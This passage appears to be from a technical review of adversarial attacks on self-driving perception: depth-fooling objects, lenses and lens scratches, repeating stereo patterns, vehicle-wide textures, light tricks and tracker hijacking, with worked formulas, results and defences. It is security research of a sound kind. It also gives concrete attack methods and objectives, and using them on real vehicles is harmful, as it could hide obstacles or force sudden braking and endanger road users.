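| DepthHints | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
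| ManyDepth | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| MonoDEVSNet | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Depth Anything | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The method beat AdvRM on all five networks only when it used two or more objects. With a single object, AdvRM did better on three of the five, although the paper presents the method as better on every network. The controls are more convincing, and they show that both the design and the position of the objects matter. Four objects generated without the adversarial nudge changed Monodepth2's estimate by −0.04, and four adversarial objects in random places changed it by 0.12. These results come from edited images, although Chen and colleagues also printed some objects and placed them in real scenes.

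### A lens in front of the camera

An attacker can also leave the scene alone and change how the camera records it. If an extra lens magnifies the image by a factor $m$, the object's apparent height becomes $mh$, and the formula gives

$$Z' = \frac{fH}{mh} = \frac{Z}{m}.$$

If the lens magnifies the image by 1.25, the car that appeared 75 pixels tall at 20 m appears 93.75 pixels tall, which gives an estimated distance of 1,500 / 93.75 = 16 m. A lens that shrinks the image to 0.8 of its size would increase the estimate to 25 m. This error is more dangerous because the following car would brake late.

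Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, first imitated such lenses by editing images. The "size formula" column below is the original estimate divided by the magnification, for comparison with what Monodepth2 actually estimated:

| Part of the image changed | Magnification | Original estimate | Size formula | Monodepth2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
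| Whole image | 1.25 | 21.1 m | 16.9 m | 16.4 m |
| Whole image | 1.67 | 21.1 m | 12.6 m | 14.0 m |
| Area around the car | 2 | 24.7 m | 12.3 m | 17.3 m |
| Area around the car | 3 | 24.7 m | 8.2 m | 11.4 m |
| Area around the car | 0.8 | 14.0 m | 17.5 m | 14.3 m |
| Area around the car | 0.6 | 14.0 m | 23.3 m | 14.8 m |

The formula works well when the whole image changes, because the other cues change with it. In the worked example, the tyres also move from 75 to 93.75 pixels below the horizon, which also corresponds to 16 m. When only the area around the car changes, the rest of the road is still consistent with the original distance. In that case, shrinking the car to 0.6 of its size changed its estimated distance by less than a metre. Zhou and colleagues seem to have used one example image for each type of change, so the exact numbers may not generalize. The pattern does agree with π-Jack's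 finding that much of the relevant information lies outside the object.

The physical tests used a smartphone and a camera on the roof of an electric car, with a target vehicle 6, 9 or 12 m away. The main results are average "error rates" of 11.48% for concave lenses, which shrink the image, and 29.84% for convex lenses, which were used to enlarge it. This rate measures the gap between the network's estimate and the distance the attacker had calculated in advance, so a low rate means that the attack was predictable, not that it was weak.

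With the target 12 m away, the roof camera's estimate was 11.7 m without a lens and between 10.6 and 13.1 m with nine concave-lens set-ups. At 6 m, eight of the nine made the target appear nearer, although they were meant to make it appear farther away. The phone's estimate changed more, from 12.7 m to as much as 16.7 m. The lenses were too small to fill the roof camera's view, so the unchanged surroundings may have limited the effect there. However, the phone's largest shift also came from a lens that covered only part of the view.

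In a CARLA simulation, a car under attack braked too late and hit a fire truck. Zhou and colleagues wrote the false distance into the simulator's depth map, so the crash shows what such an error could cause but doesn't show that a lens would produce it. They also point out that the lens blurs part of the image. Three existing blur detectors found the blurred area, and a car could use one to warn the driver.

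### Scratches that need a bright light

A scratch on the camera's lens or cover is much less conspicuous than an extra lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, from June 2026, describes an attack called SLASH in which a scratch turns bright points of light into long streaks. These points are the target vehicle's headlights at night and sunlight reflected off its bodywork by day. The streaks cross the vehicle's outline and disturb the edges and contrast that the depth estimate depends on. Without a suitable light, the image looks normal.

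The attacker can't adjust a scratch once it is there, so one scratch pattern has to work for a whole sequence of images. The researchers searched for patterns by simulating the streaks on nuScenes recordings and scoring the depth network's output. They optimised separate patterns to move the vehicle closer and farther. These are the average changes in estimated distance at night:

| Depth network | Random scratches | Optimised for closer | Optimised for farther |
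|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

An attacker has to make the scratch before knowing which vehicles the car will meet. On scenes and vehicles not used in the optimisation, the patterns kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, depending on the network, the direction and the time of day. This result held only for vehicles at similar distances and angles.

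In the physical test, a white SUV drove towards two cameras placed side by side, one with a scratched cover and one with a clean cover. The effect was strongest when the SUV was 15 to 30 m away. In the clearest case, the network placed it at about 26 m instead of 20 m. With the SUV's lights off at night, the same scratched cover changed md4all's estimate by only 0.1% on average, which is good evidence that the light, not the scratch alone, causes the error. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results.

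However, the cameras were stationary, and the researchers haven't tested cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have them. The attack also fails when streaks from many lights hide the optimised one. A second camera doesn't guarantee protection. When one side of a commercial stereo camera was scratched, it measured a surface 21 m away as about 2 m away.

### When a wrong distance becomes a missing car

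Cheng and colleagues' patch changed only the depth estimate, yet the 3D detector lost the car almost completely. The reason is the way the detector receives its data. It was PointPillars, a model designed for LiDAR, and the software supplied it with *pseudo-LiDAR*, a cloud of points calculated from the depth map. A pixel at $(u,v)$ with depth $Z$ becomes a point with sideways and vertical coordinates

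$$X = \frac{(u-c_x)\,Z}{f}, \qquad Y = \frac{(v-c_y)\,Z}{f},$$

where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image. Both coordinates grow in proportion to depth. If an attack doubled the depth of every pixel on a car 1.8 m wide, the cloud would describe a car twice as far away and 3.6 m wide, which is unlike anything in the detector's training data.

The errors are also uneven, which distorts the car's shape. On Monodepth2, the patch shifted 65% of the car's pixels by at least 10 m, and PointPillars then missed the car in 95% of the digital scenes. On ManyDepth, the average depth error was less than half as large, but PointPillars missed the car in 98% of the scenes. Distortion therefore seems to matter more than the size of the error. A small, even shift would probably leave a recognisable car in slightly the wrong place.

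*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* tests three detectors that compute 3D boxes directly from the image. At night, the scratches changed the estimated distance to a vehicle by up to 8.5%, but each detector lost fewer than 1% of the vehicles. By day, the shifts were smaller, and the detectors lost 5% to 8% of the vehicles. The researchers suggest that such detectors are steadier because they have learned the usual size of each type of object.

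An attack on depth can also hide a vehicle by degrading the image. Some of Zhou and colleagues' convex lenses blurred the target so much that the detector YOLOv8 missed it. When headlights pointed straight at the scratched camera, glare overwhelmed the image and the detector missed the vehicle in every frame, compared with 6.1% of frames for the clean camera.

If a car uses one network to find objects and another to estimate their distance, an attacker may want to fool both. An object that escapes the detector could still appear as an obstacle in the depth map. BiTAA ("bi-task adversarial attack") therefore targets detection and depth together.

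### Adversarial training without correct answers

Adversarial training relies on correct depths, but self-supervised depth networks are trained without them. Developers can add adversarial objects to the training videos and train the network as usual. But if the same object appears in every frame, the network may learn a depth that is consistent across frames but wrong.

In 2023, Zhiyuan Cheng, who also led the 2022 patch study, and colleagues published a method that avoids this by adding the object to only the later of two consecutive frames. The method trains the network to estimate the same depth with and without the object, using the clean frame in place of the correct answer.

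Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested both versions against π-Jack, using 100 examples of the attack for training. The table gives the remaining average error:

| Depth network | No defence | Object in every frame | Object in the later frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 14.75 m | 13.87 m | 12.33 m |
| DepthHints | 12.82 m | 10.93 m | 9.91 m |
| ManyDepth | 11.30 m | 9.61 m | 8.72 m |

The newer method reduced the error by 16% to 23%, leaving errors of 9 to 12 m. Zheng, Hu and colleagues attribute the modest gain to the small number of training examples. They add that this defence works better against patches.

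Zhao and colleagues' patches had less effect on a network hardened with the newer method than on the original. However, the hardened network made considerable errors on unaltered cars, and these would occur on every journey. In the scratch study, the researchers bypassed adversarial training by optimising a new scratch against the retrained network. Lyu and colleagues had not tried this kind of adaptive attack on their own retrained models.

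Cleaning up the image before estimating depth has not solved the problem either. Cheng and colleagues tried five standard methods, including JPEG compression and adding noise. Four left an error of more than 5 m. The fifth, median blurring, weakened the attack but also made the estimates for unaltered cars much worse, and Zhao and colleagues found the same.

### Newer depth networks

Many of the results above concern networks from 2019 to 2021, and some newer ones are harder to fool. Depth Anything, a 2024 transformer, was the most resistant of the five networks Chen and colleagues tested. AdvRM's road patch raised Monodepth2's distance estimate by 31% but Depth Anything's by only 4%. Four generated objects still raised Depth Anything's estimate by 29%, which would place a car 20 m away at almost 26 m.

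Kusakabe and colleagues used projected light to attack the small version of Depth Anything V2. They measured how much of the depth difference between an object and the wall behind it remained under attack, from 1 (object intact) to 0 (object vanished). A locker in their model room scored 0.31 and merged with the wall except at its edges. This result comes from one object in a fixed scene, with a pattern made for that scene, so it shows that the network can fail but not how often it would fail on a road.

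Recent networks can still be vulnerable. DCPI-Depth, from 2025, had the largest shift of any network in the scratch study, at 35.9%. RobustDepth's good result against 3D2Fool suggests that varied training data may help more than a newer design, although the researchers did not test that explanation separately.

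## Repeating patterns that mislead stereo cameras

A stereo camera photographs the scene from two positions at once. Software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them, without relying on object sizes or learned depth cues. On a fence or a striped surface, many points look alike, so the software may pair the wrong ones.

### Distance from two views

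Suppose two identical cameras point straight ahead, a distance $B$ apart. A point at distance $Z$, and $X$ to the side of the left camera, appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the centre of the left image. The same point is $X-B$ to the side of the right camera, so it appears at $f(X-B)/Z$ in the right image. The difference between these positions is the disparity:

$$d = \frac{fX}{Z} - \frac{f(X-B)}{Z} = \frac{fB}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

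The focal length $f$ and the camera spacing $B$ are fixed, so the software only has to measure the disparity $d$. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, $fB$ is 84 pixel-metres, and a car 10 m away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the software pairs the wrong points, it could measure 4.2 pixels and place the car at 20 m, or measure 12.6 pixels and place it at 6.7 m.

Both errors are 4.2 pixels, but one adds 10 m and the other removes only 3.3 m. The difference grows with distance:

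| True distance | True disparity | Estimate if disparity is 4.2 pixels too small | Estimate if disparity is 4.2 pixels too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 16.8 pixels | 6.7 m | 4 m |
| 10 m | 8.4 pixels | 20 m | 6.7 m |
| 20 m | 4.2 pixels | Infinite | 10 m |

Small disparity errors change the estimated distance by about $Z^2/(fB)$ per pixel, which is 0.3 m at a distance of 5 m and 4.8 m at 20 m. An error can make an object appear any distance farther away, but no closer than the camera itself.

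### Searching for the same patch

The software first corrects lens distortion and aligns the images so that each point lies in the same row in both. *Block matching*, the simplest method, takes a small square of pixels from the left image and slides it along that row in the right image. At each shift $d$ it calculates a matching cost $C(x,d)$, such as the total difference in brightness, and it keeps the shift with the lowest cost.

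On most surfaces with some visible detail, one shift is clearly the best. On a surface that repeats every $s$ pixels, the block looks the same after each repeat. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express this as

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. If the car at 10 m has stripes that repeat every 4.2 pixels, then shifts of 4.2, 8.4 and 12.6 pixels all match almost equally well. These are the three disparities in the example above.

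The ambiguity also affects stereo methods that don't use neural networks. Sabater, Almansa and Morel (2011) discussed it in *Meaningful Matches in Stereovision* as a known cause of errors in block matching, sometimes called the "stroboscopic phenomenon". Semi-global matching, a more elaborate classical method, adds a penalty when neighbouring pixels have very different disparities. This removes isolated errors, but the blocks on a striped surface can all shift by the same wrong amount, so that the penalty applies only at the surface's edges.

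Neural networks for stereo depth have the same problem. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual design into four stages. The network extracts features from both images, calculates a matching cost for every pixel at every possible disparity, and smooths these costs using the surrounding pixels. It then converts the costs into probabilities and uses them to calculate an average disparity. Averaging can add a further error. If a network gives equal probability to 4.2 and 8.4 pixels, the average is 6.3 pixels, which corresponds to 13.3 m, a distance that fits neither match.

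### What decides between near-equal matches

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., CCS 2026) traces the vulnerability to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. Small imperfections in either rarely matter on an ordinary surface, because the correct match fits much better than any other. On stripes, wrong matches fit almost as well, so the same imperfections can cause the system to choose one of them.

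The running example shows one way in which sampling could decide the result. Basic block matching tries shifts of whole pixels and refines the best one afterwards. Suppose it searches from 4 to 14 pixels, which covers distances from 21 m down to 6 m:

| Candidate | Exact disparity | Nearest whole-pixel shift | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farther false match | 4.2 pixels | 4 | 0.2 pixels |
| True match | 8.4 pixels | 8 | 0.4 pixels |
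| Nearer false match | 12.6 pixels | 13 | 0.4 pixels |

The stripes line up best at a shift of 4, so the software would place the car about 20 m away. If the car moves half a metre, to about 9.5 m, the exact disparities become 4.4, 8.8 and 13.2 pixels. The true match and the nearer false match are then each 0.2 pixels out of line, while the farther false match is 0.4 pixels out and is no longer the best match.

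Calibration can similarly affect which stripes the software matches between the two images. To correct lens distortion, the software recalculates each pixel from its neighbours, which blurs the two images slightly differently. A small alignment error also moves the stripes by a fraction of a pixel.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that an attacker can use these effects to control the estimated depth of a real obstacle quite finely. Unlike most attacks on cameras, this one uses simple repeating patterns that don't need to be optimised against a neural network.

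### Emergency braking after half a second

The researchers tested two classical algorithms (block matching and semi-global block matching) and three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch). They also tested SGM-DDC, which combines stereo images with LiDAR data, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they found the same basic weakness across sensors, algorithms and AI models. Since the classical algorithms contain no neural network, this is good evidence that the weakness comes from the matching problem.

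On the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or up to 12 m closer than they were. The larger shift is away from the camera, as the geometry would suggest. An obstacle that appeared 12 m closer must have been more than 12 m away.

For the driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following car's perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, and an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular automated driving framework. The team used a real vehicle and sensors at the university's closed test facility, but the evidence for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes from the CARLA simulator.

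A false close obstacle only has to last until the car brakes, whereas hiding a stop sign would take far longer than half a second. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that sudden hard braking endangers the vehicles behind. Making an obstacle appear too far away could cause the car to brake too late, but the reported braking result concerns an obstacle that appeared too close.

A small pattern in the right place can be enough to mislead the cameras. Rampazzi notes that such errors "can also happen naturally", because fences and other regularly spaced objects produce the same ambiguity. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to fix the problem even if it considers an attack unlikely.

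Strong daylight would probably weaken a projected pattern. Printed patterns avoid this problem, but a simple repeating pattern works poorly on a small printed patch.

### Why gaps matter in print

Earlier attacks had added repeating noise to the entire image, which nobody can do on a street. Xing and colleagues tried repetition inside a patch instead. They placed patches digitally in KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives, and estimated depth with the network RAFT-Stereo. In their example, the patch was 7 m away:

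| Pattern in the patch | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Repeated texture without gaps | 7.1 m |
| With horizontal gaps | 7.2 m |
| With vertical gaps | 12.7 m |
| With a grid of gaps | 14.1 m |

Plain repetition had practically no effect. At 20 m, horizontal gaps raised the distance estimate to about 24 m, and vertical gaps often raised it to about 30 m. Averages over a range of gap widths show a similar ranking. The software searches for matches along rows, so vertical gaps, which divide the pattern from left to right, probably create more false matches.

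Xing and colleagues conclude that plain repetition creates too little ambiguity within a small patch. This may be partly because the network's smoothing stage also uses the area around the patch, where the correct matches are clear. Gaps add strong edges to the pattern, which should also survive printing, changes of light and camera blur better than fine texture does. That would explain why spacing matters so much in the physical world.

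Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. They described patches by nine visual attributes, such as shape, brightness, repetition and blur, which gave about 44,000 combinations. A reinforcement learning program searched these combinations using only the output of the depth networks. The patterns it found for nine networks all had many holes, repeated blocks and a clear texture. Changing any one of these features noticeably weakened the attack.

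They also optimised patches pixel by pixel, as most earlier attacks had, and tested whether a patch built on one network worked on another. These patches transferred poorly for 61 to 72 of the 72 pairs of networks, depending on which stage of the network the attack targeted. They apparently exploit details of one network, while holes and repetition disrupt the matching that all the networks perform.

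Liu and colleagues measured success by the share of a patch's pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. For the example camera and a car at 10 m, a pixel would count as wrong if its estimated distance was above 15.6 m or below 7.4 m. In low light, their patterns corrupted more than 40% of the patch, compared with almost none for the pixel-optimised patches. They tested the patterns in CARLA and on a real ground vehicle with industrial stereo cameras.

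The final version of DepthVanish optimises the gaps and the texture together. Its target is a disparity of zero, which corresponds to infinite distance. One part of the objective pushes every pixel towards black or white, and a smoothness penalty joins these pixels into solid areas, so that clear gaps form. The table gives the share of the patch that registered as several times farther away than it was, for three of the five networks:

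| Network | Earlier repeating pattern | Fixed grid of gaps | DepthVanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 6.2% | 3.4% | 55.3% |
| DeepPruner | 8.3% | 55.4% | 97.1% |
| STTR | 4.6% | 5.2% | 92.4% |

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the earlier pattern isn't entirely fair, because its designers meant it to cover a whole image. The fixed grid is a better comparison, and it shows that the exact shape of the gaps matters a great deal for some networks.

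Xing and colleagues also tested printed patches by fixing them to a white board and photographing it twice with a phone, which they moved between shots. The patches generally registered as far away, but the errors were smaller than in the digital tests, which the researchers attribute to the light and imprecise photography. They then used a RealSense D435i, a commercial stereo camera, and the patches disrupted its depth maps even when turned to different angles. The paper shows example depth maps for these physical tests but gives no success rates, and none of the tests involved a moving car.

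### Textures over a whole vehicle

A patch that appears infinitely far away leaves a hole in the depth map, but the outline of the vehicle around it may still be visible. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) try to remove the outline too. Their *merging attack* covers the entire vehicle with a texture that gives it the same estimated depth as its background.

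The background isn't equally far away everywhere. Near the tyres it is the road just beside the car, while near the roof it may be a building much farther down the street. The researchers therefore divide the vehicle into an upper and a lower part and minimise

$$(D_{\text{up}} - G_{\text{up}})^2 + (D_{\text{low}} - G_{\text{low}})^2,$$

where $D$ is the average estimated depth of each part of the vehicle and $G$ is that of the background next to it. Further terms keep the texture smooth and printable.

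The optimisation adjusts the texture to mislead a particular network, as the camouflage attacks on detectors do, and doesn't rely on a repeating pattern. But the software has to render the vehicle separately for each camera. When Zhao and colleagues used the left camera's viewpoint for both images instead, the resulting texture changed the estimated depth of only 2% of the vehicle's pixels, compared with 57% for the full method.

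In the CARLA simulator, the researchers measured how much of the vehicle still stood out from its background in the depth map. They also ran the results through Apollo's driving software and counted collisions. PASM is an earlier patch for attacking stereo cameras, from 2024.

| Network | Normal paint: stands out | Random texture: stands out | PASM: stands out | Merging texture: stands out | Collisions with PASM | Collisions with merging texture |
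|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 63% | 68% | 48% | 6% | 13% | 74% |
| GA-Net | 64% | 68% | 41% | 7% | 12% | 69% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 79% | 79% | 50% | 8% | 7% | 62% |
| CREStereo | 68% | 68% | 43% | 7% | 15% | 70% |
| AnyStereo | 57% | 58% | 47% | 6% | 15% | 76% |

Neither normal paint nor a random texture led to any collisions, so the optimised colours matter. In one scenario, the simulated car slowed and changed lanes behind a normally painted vehicle, but kept its speed and lane behind the textured one and ran into it. The texture also transferred fairly well. When the researchers optimised it on PSMNet and tested it on RAFT-Stereo, 13% of the vehicle stood out.

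All of the collisions happened in simulation. For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues put the texture on a 1:30-scale 3D-printed car and took 300 pairs of photographs with two phones. Between 7% and 10% of the textured car stood out, compared with 40% to 56% of the plain one. The test shows that the printed colours can still mislead the networks, but it is much weaker evidence about a full-size car in traffic.

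### Two lights and a false obstacle

An older attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), uses light to create a false obstacle. Zhou, Yan and colleagues, who later developed the lens attack on single cameras, aim two light sources at a stereo camera from a distance. One light is the most prominent feature in the left image and the other is the most prominent in the right, so the software matches the two bright spots as if they were one object.

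The disparity the camera measures does not correspond to the distance of either light. If the spots are 42 pixels apart in the two images, the example camera would report an obstacle at 2 m. A variant uses lens flare, the pale discs that strong light produces inside a lens. Each camera records a disc at a slightly different place, and the software matches the discs to each other. Zhou and colleagues deceived two commercial cameras, a ZED and an Intel RealSense, with these methods.

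DoubleStar and the repeating patterns both cause false matches, but for different reasons, and the difference matters for defences. On a striped car, the true match is still available, but false ones look much like it. With DoubleStar's two lights, the false match may be the only plausible one, because the brightest object in the left image is a different light from the brightest object in the right image.

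### Comparing the best match with its rivals

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defences did not stop their attack. Some common checks would also fail on repeating patterns. One discards a match if the matched parts of the two images differ too much, but in a false match on stripes they are very similar. Another calculates disparity from left to right and again from right to left, then discards pixels where the results disagree. On a repeating pattern, both searches can produce the same false match.

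Their own defence uses similarity scores, which measure how well the two images match at each possible disparity, to detect and suppress false depths while the system is running. For classical algorithms, the software recognises a repeating pattern and keeps the algorithm from choosing a wrong depth. For neural networks, the researchers modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi contrasts this with simply training a model on more examples of the problem.

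The basic idea of comparing rival matches is much older. *CNN-based Cost Volume Analysis as Confidence Measure for Dense Matching* (2019) describes how the matching costs on a repetitive surface typically have no distinct lowest point. *On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era* (2021) lists several measures that compare the best match with the second best. Sabater and colleagues describe a rule of this kind from SIFT, a method for matching features between images, which accepts a match only if

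$$C_{\text{best}} \le 0.6 \times C_{\text{second}}.$$

Suppose the best match on an ordinary surface has a matching cost of 10 and the second-best has a cost of 50. The limit is 30, so the software accepts the best match. On stripes, the costs might be 10 and 11. The limit is then 6.6, so the software rejects the best match even though its cost is still 10.

A rule like this suits the attack because a repeating pattern always leaves the true match almost as good as the false one. It would probably work less well against DoubleStar, where there may be no other match almost as good as the false one. Its effect on the textures that Zhao and colleagues optimised is harder to predict, since those textures target the whole network and not just the matching costs.

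Classical software has already calculated the matching costs, so comparing them should take little extra computing. The larger drawback is missing data. Sabater and colleagues estimate that only 40% to 80% of the pixels in real scenes can be matched reliably, and a strict rule leaves the rest without a distance. An attacker who can no longer make a striped car appear 20 m away might still be able to prevent the software from measuring its distance at all. To be safe, the driving software would have to treat such a gap as a possible obstacle or fill it with data from another sensor. But a car that slows down for every gap would also slow down for ordinary fences.

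## Taking over an object's track with a few false boxes

The planner relies on the tracker's estimates of how objects are moving. The tracker also keeps following objects that the detector briefly misses, which helped the simulated car stop for signs that carried adversarial stickers. It does this by predicting where the undetected object has gone, and an attacker can make that prediction wrong with only a few false boxes.

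### Tracking by detection

Trackers usually use *tracking by detection*, assigning the detector's boxes to *tracks*, which are records of individual objects. Each track has its own Kalman filter.

Suppose images arrive every $\Delta t$ seconds. In one dimension, the filter starts from the position $x_{k-1}$ and velocity $v_{k-1}$ that it estimated after the previous image, and predicts

$$x_k^- = x_{k-1} + v_{k-1}\,\Delta t, \qquad v_k^- = v_{k-1}.$$

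The tracker then compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new ones. *TrackShield* (2026) describes how common trackers score each possible pair by overlap or appearance and then choose a set of pairs. Trackers that score by overlap usually reject any pair whose intersection over union falls below a threshold.

If the tracker matches a box at position $z_k$ to the track, the filter corrects both estimates:

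$$x_k = x_k^- + \alpha\,(z_k - x_k^-), \qquad v_k = v_k^- + \frac{\beta}{\Delta t}\,(z_k - x_k^-).$$

The gains $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the correction. The filter calculates them from its own uncertainty:

$$\alpha = \frac{p}{p+\sigma^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{p+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the variance of the predicted position, $c$ is the covariance between the predicted position and velocity, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise the developers expect in the detector's boxes. A higher $\sigma^2$ gives more weight to the prediction and less to the new box. Under steady conditions, the gains soon become constant.

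If no box matches, there is nothing to correct. The prediction becomes the new estimate, and the track keeps moving at its last velocity.

The tracker creates a track only after detecting an object in $H$ consecutive images, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes a track only after $R$ consecutive images without a match, so a few missed detections don't end the track. Commonly recommended values are 0.2 seconds of images for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 images at 30 images per second.

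### Three attacked frames, worked through

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, introduced an attack called *tracker hijacking*. (These are not the Jia and Lu who developed the FTE attack on signs.) The attacker suppresses an object's true box and creates a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the object's track. When the tracker corrects the track to fit the false box, it gives the track a false velocity. Once the track has moved far enough from the real object, the tracker no longer matches the two.

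In this example, a van 2 m wide stays in its lane, with a sideways position and velocity of zero. The camera records 30 images per second, and the tracker accepts a match if the overlap is at least 0.5. The gains have settled at $\alpha = 5/9$ and $\beta = 2/9$. These numbers are invented, but a Kalman filter can produce this pair of gains.

If two boxes of the van's size are $s$ metres apart sideways, their overlap is

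$$\frac{2-s}{2+s}.$$

The tracker therefore accepts a false box up to 0.67 m from the predicted position. The attacker places one at 0.6 m, where the overlap is 0.54. The filter moves the track by 5/9 × 0.6 = 0.33 m and gives it a sideways speed of 2/9 × 0.6 × 30 = 4 m/s. In the next two frames the attacker only hides the van.

| Frame | Detector's output | Predicted position | Overlap of prediction and real van | Track after the frame |
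|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacked) | False box at 0.60 m | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.33 m, 4 m/s |
| 2 (attacked) | Nothing | 0.47 m | 0.62 | 0.47 m, 4 m/s |
| 3 (attacked) | Nothing | 0.60 m | 0.54 | 0.60 m, 4 m/s |
| 4 | Van at 0 m | 0.73 m | 0.46 | 0.73 m, 4 m/s |
| 5 | Van at 0 m | 0.87 m | 0.40 | 0.87 m, 4 m/s |
| 6 | Van at 0 m | 1.00 m | 0.33 | 1.00 m, 4 m/s |
| 9 | Van at 0 m | 1.40 m | 0.18 | 1.40 m, 4 m/s |

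The detector works normally again from frame 4, but the van's overlap with its own track is now below 0.5, so the tracker treats the van as a new object. It creates a track for the van only in frame 9, after six detections. The old track continues sideways without matching any detections. With $R = 60$, the tracker deletes the old track in frame 61, when it is 8.3 m from the van.

If the attack had stopped after frame 1, the van would have matched its track in frame 2 with an overlap of 0.62, and the correction would have cut the false speed from 4 m/s to 0.9 m/s. Stopping after frame 2 would also have failed, because the overlap in frame 3 is still 0.54. If the attacker had only hidden the van for all three frames, the track would have stayed at zero and matched the van again in frame 4.

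To choose the false box, Jia and colleagues solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; M(b+\delta,\ \text{track}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M \le \lambda,$$

where $b$ is the true box, $\delta$ is the shift in the attacker's chosen direction, and $M$ is a matching cost that rises as the overlap falls. The tracker accepts a match up to the cost $\lambda$, so the solution is the largest shift that it still accepts. The false box must also overlap the patch, because a pattern influences the detector most strongly nearby.

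### Into the lane or out of it

The effect on the road depends on the direction of the shift. In a *move-in attack*, the attacker shifts the false box from the true position of a vehicle parked beside the road towards the lane. The planner then receives a track that shows the vehicle pulling out, and the self-driving car may brake hard. At 4 m/s, a parked vehicle 3 m from the middle of the lane would appear to reach it in 0.75 seconds, well within the 2 seconds before the tracker deletes the track.

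In a *move-out attack*, the target is the vehicle ahead and the false box lies towards the roadside. The track leaves the lane, and the car may speed up or fail to brake. This attack has much less time to work, because the real vehicle gets a new track after six detections, or 0.2 seconds. A car at 60 km/h covers only 3.3 m in that time. In the example, the false track is then 1.4 m to the side and still partly in the lane. However, trajectory prediction would already forecast that the van will leave the lane.

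### The evidence from 2020

Jia and colleagues tested hijacking on 20 video clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, half for each attack direction. They used YOLOv3 to detect objects, and a Kalman filter and overlap matching to track them. An attack counted as successful if the target's box no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended. Success took two to three attacked frames on average. With three attacked frames, the success rate was nearly 100%, while an earlier attack that only hid the object reached at most about 25%.

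Even that 25% depended on how the automated car moved. If the car turned while the target was hidden, the target could reappear away from its predicted position and fail to match.

When only one frame was attacked, hijacking succeeded in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much noise the filter was set to expect. Making a parked vehicle seem to move into the lane generally took fewer frames than making a vehicle seem to move out of it. As a car drives past a parked vehicle, the parked vehicle drifts towards the edge of the image. A false movement towards the middle reverses that drift, which makes it harder for the real box to match the track again.

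Jia and colleagues also estimate that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate of over 98%, because even 59 misses out of 60 would leave the track in place. Later papers often repeat this figure, including the 2026 survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. The figure is, if anything, too low for $R = 60$. If misses were independent, an attack that worked in 98% of frames would cause 60 misses in a row only 30% of the time. The required rate is much lower for trackers that delete tracks sooner. The tracker in the stop-sign simulations deleted an object after six misses, and by the same calculation, an attack that worked in 90% of frames would cause six in a row 53% of the time.

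A more serious limitation is that the near-100% result counts only frames in which the attack on the detector worked. In *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that the 2020 paper did not evaluate its method for generating patches. The 2020 paper's tests were all digital, and they show what a few well-placed false boxes do to a tracker but not that a patch can produce them.

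### ControlLoc's two stages

In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to produce those boxes with a physical pattern. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 one. The team's rebuilt version of the 2020 patch method succeeded in only 21% of digital tests.

ControlLoc first chooses where on the target's rear to put the patch. It finds the most sensitive area with an adjustable mask, much as Cheng and colleagues did for fusion models, but also pushes the strongest parts of the mask into one rectangle the size of the patch. The search takes only 20 rounds of optimisation. Patches in the chosen position succeeded in 85% of tests, compared with 20% for patches in random positions.

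The software next designs the pattern. It moves the true box step by step in the attacker's chosen direction and keeps the last position that still overlaps enough for the tracker to match it to the object. It then finds the detector's candidate box closest to that position and designs the pattern to strengthen that box and suppress the candidates on the real vehicle.

These aims conflict with the need to give the false box the right shape and position. The 2020 method added everything into one weighted sum. The false box starts with a score so low that small changes to the pattern barely affect it, so the optimisation mostly works on its position and the box never appears. A much larger weight on the score makes the box appear, but in the wrong place. ControlLoc instead optimises one aim at a time:

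$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{position}} & \text{if the false box survives and the true ones don't,} \\ L_{\text{score}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$L_{\text{score}}$ falls as the false box gains confidence and the true boxes lose it. $L_{\text{position}}$ falls as the false box approaches its intended position and shape. If adjusting its position makes the false box disappear or a true box return, the next step goes back to reducing $L_{\text{score}}$.

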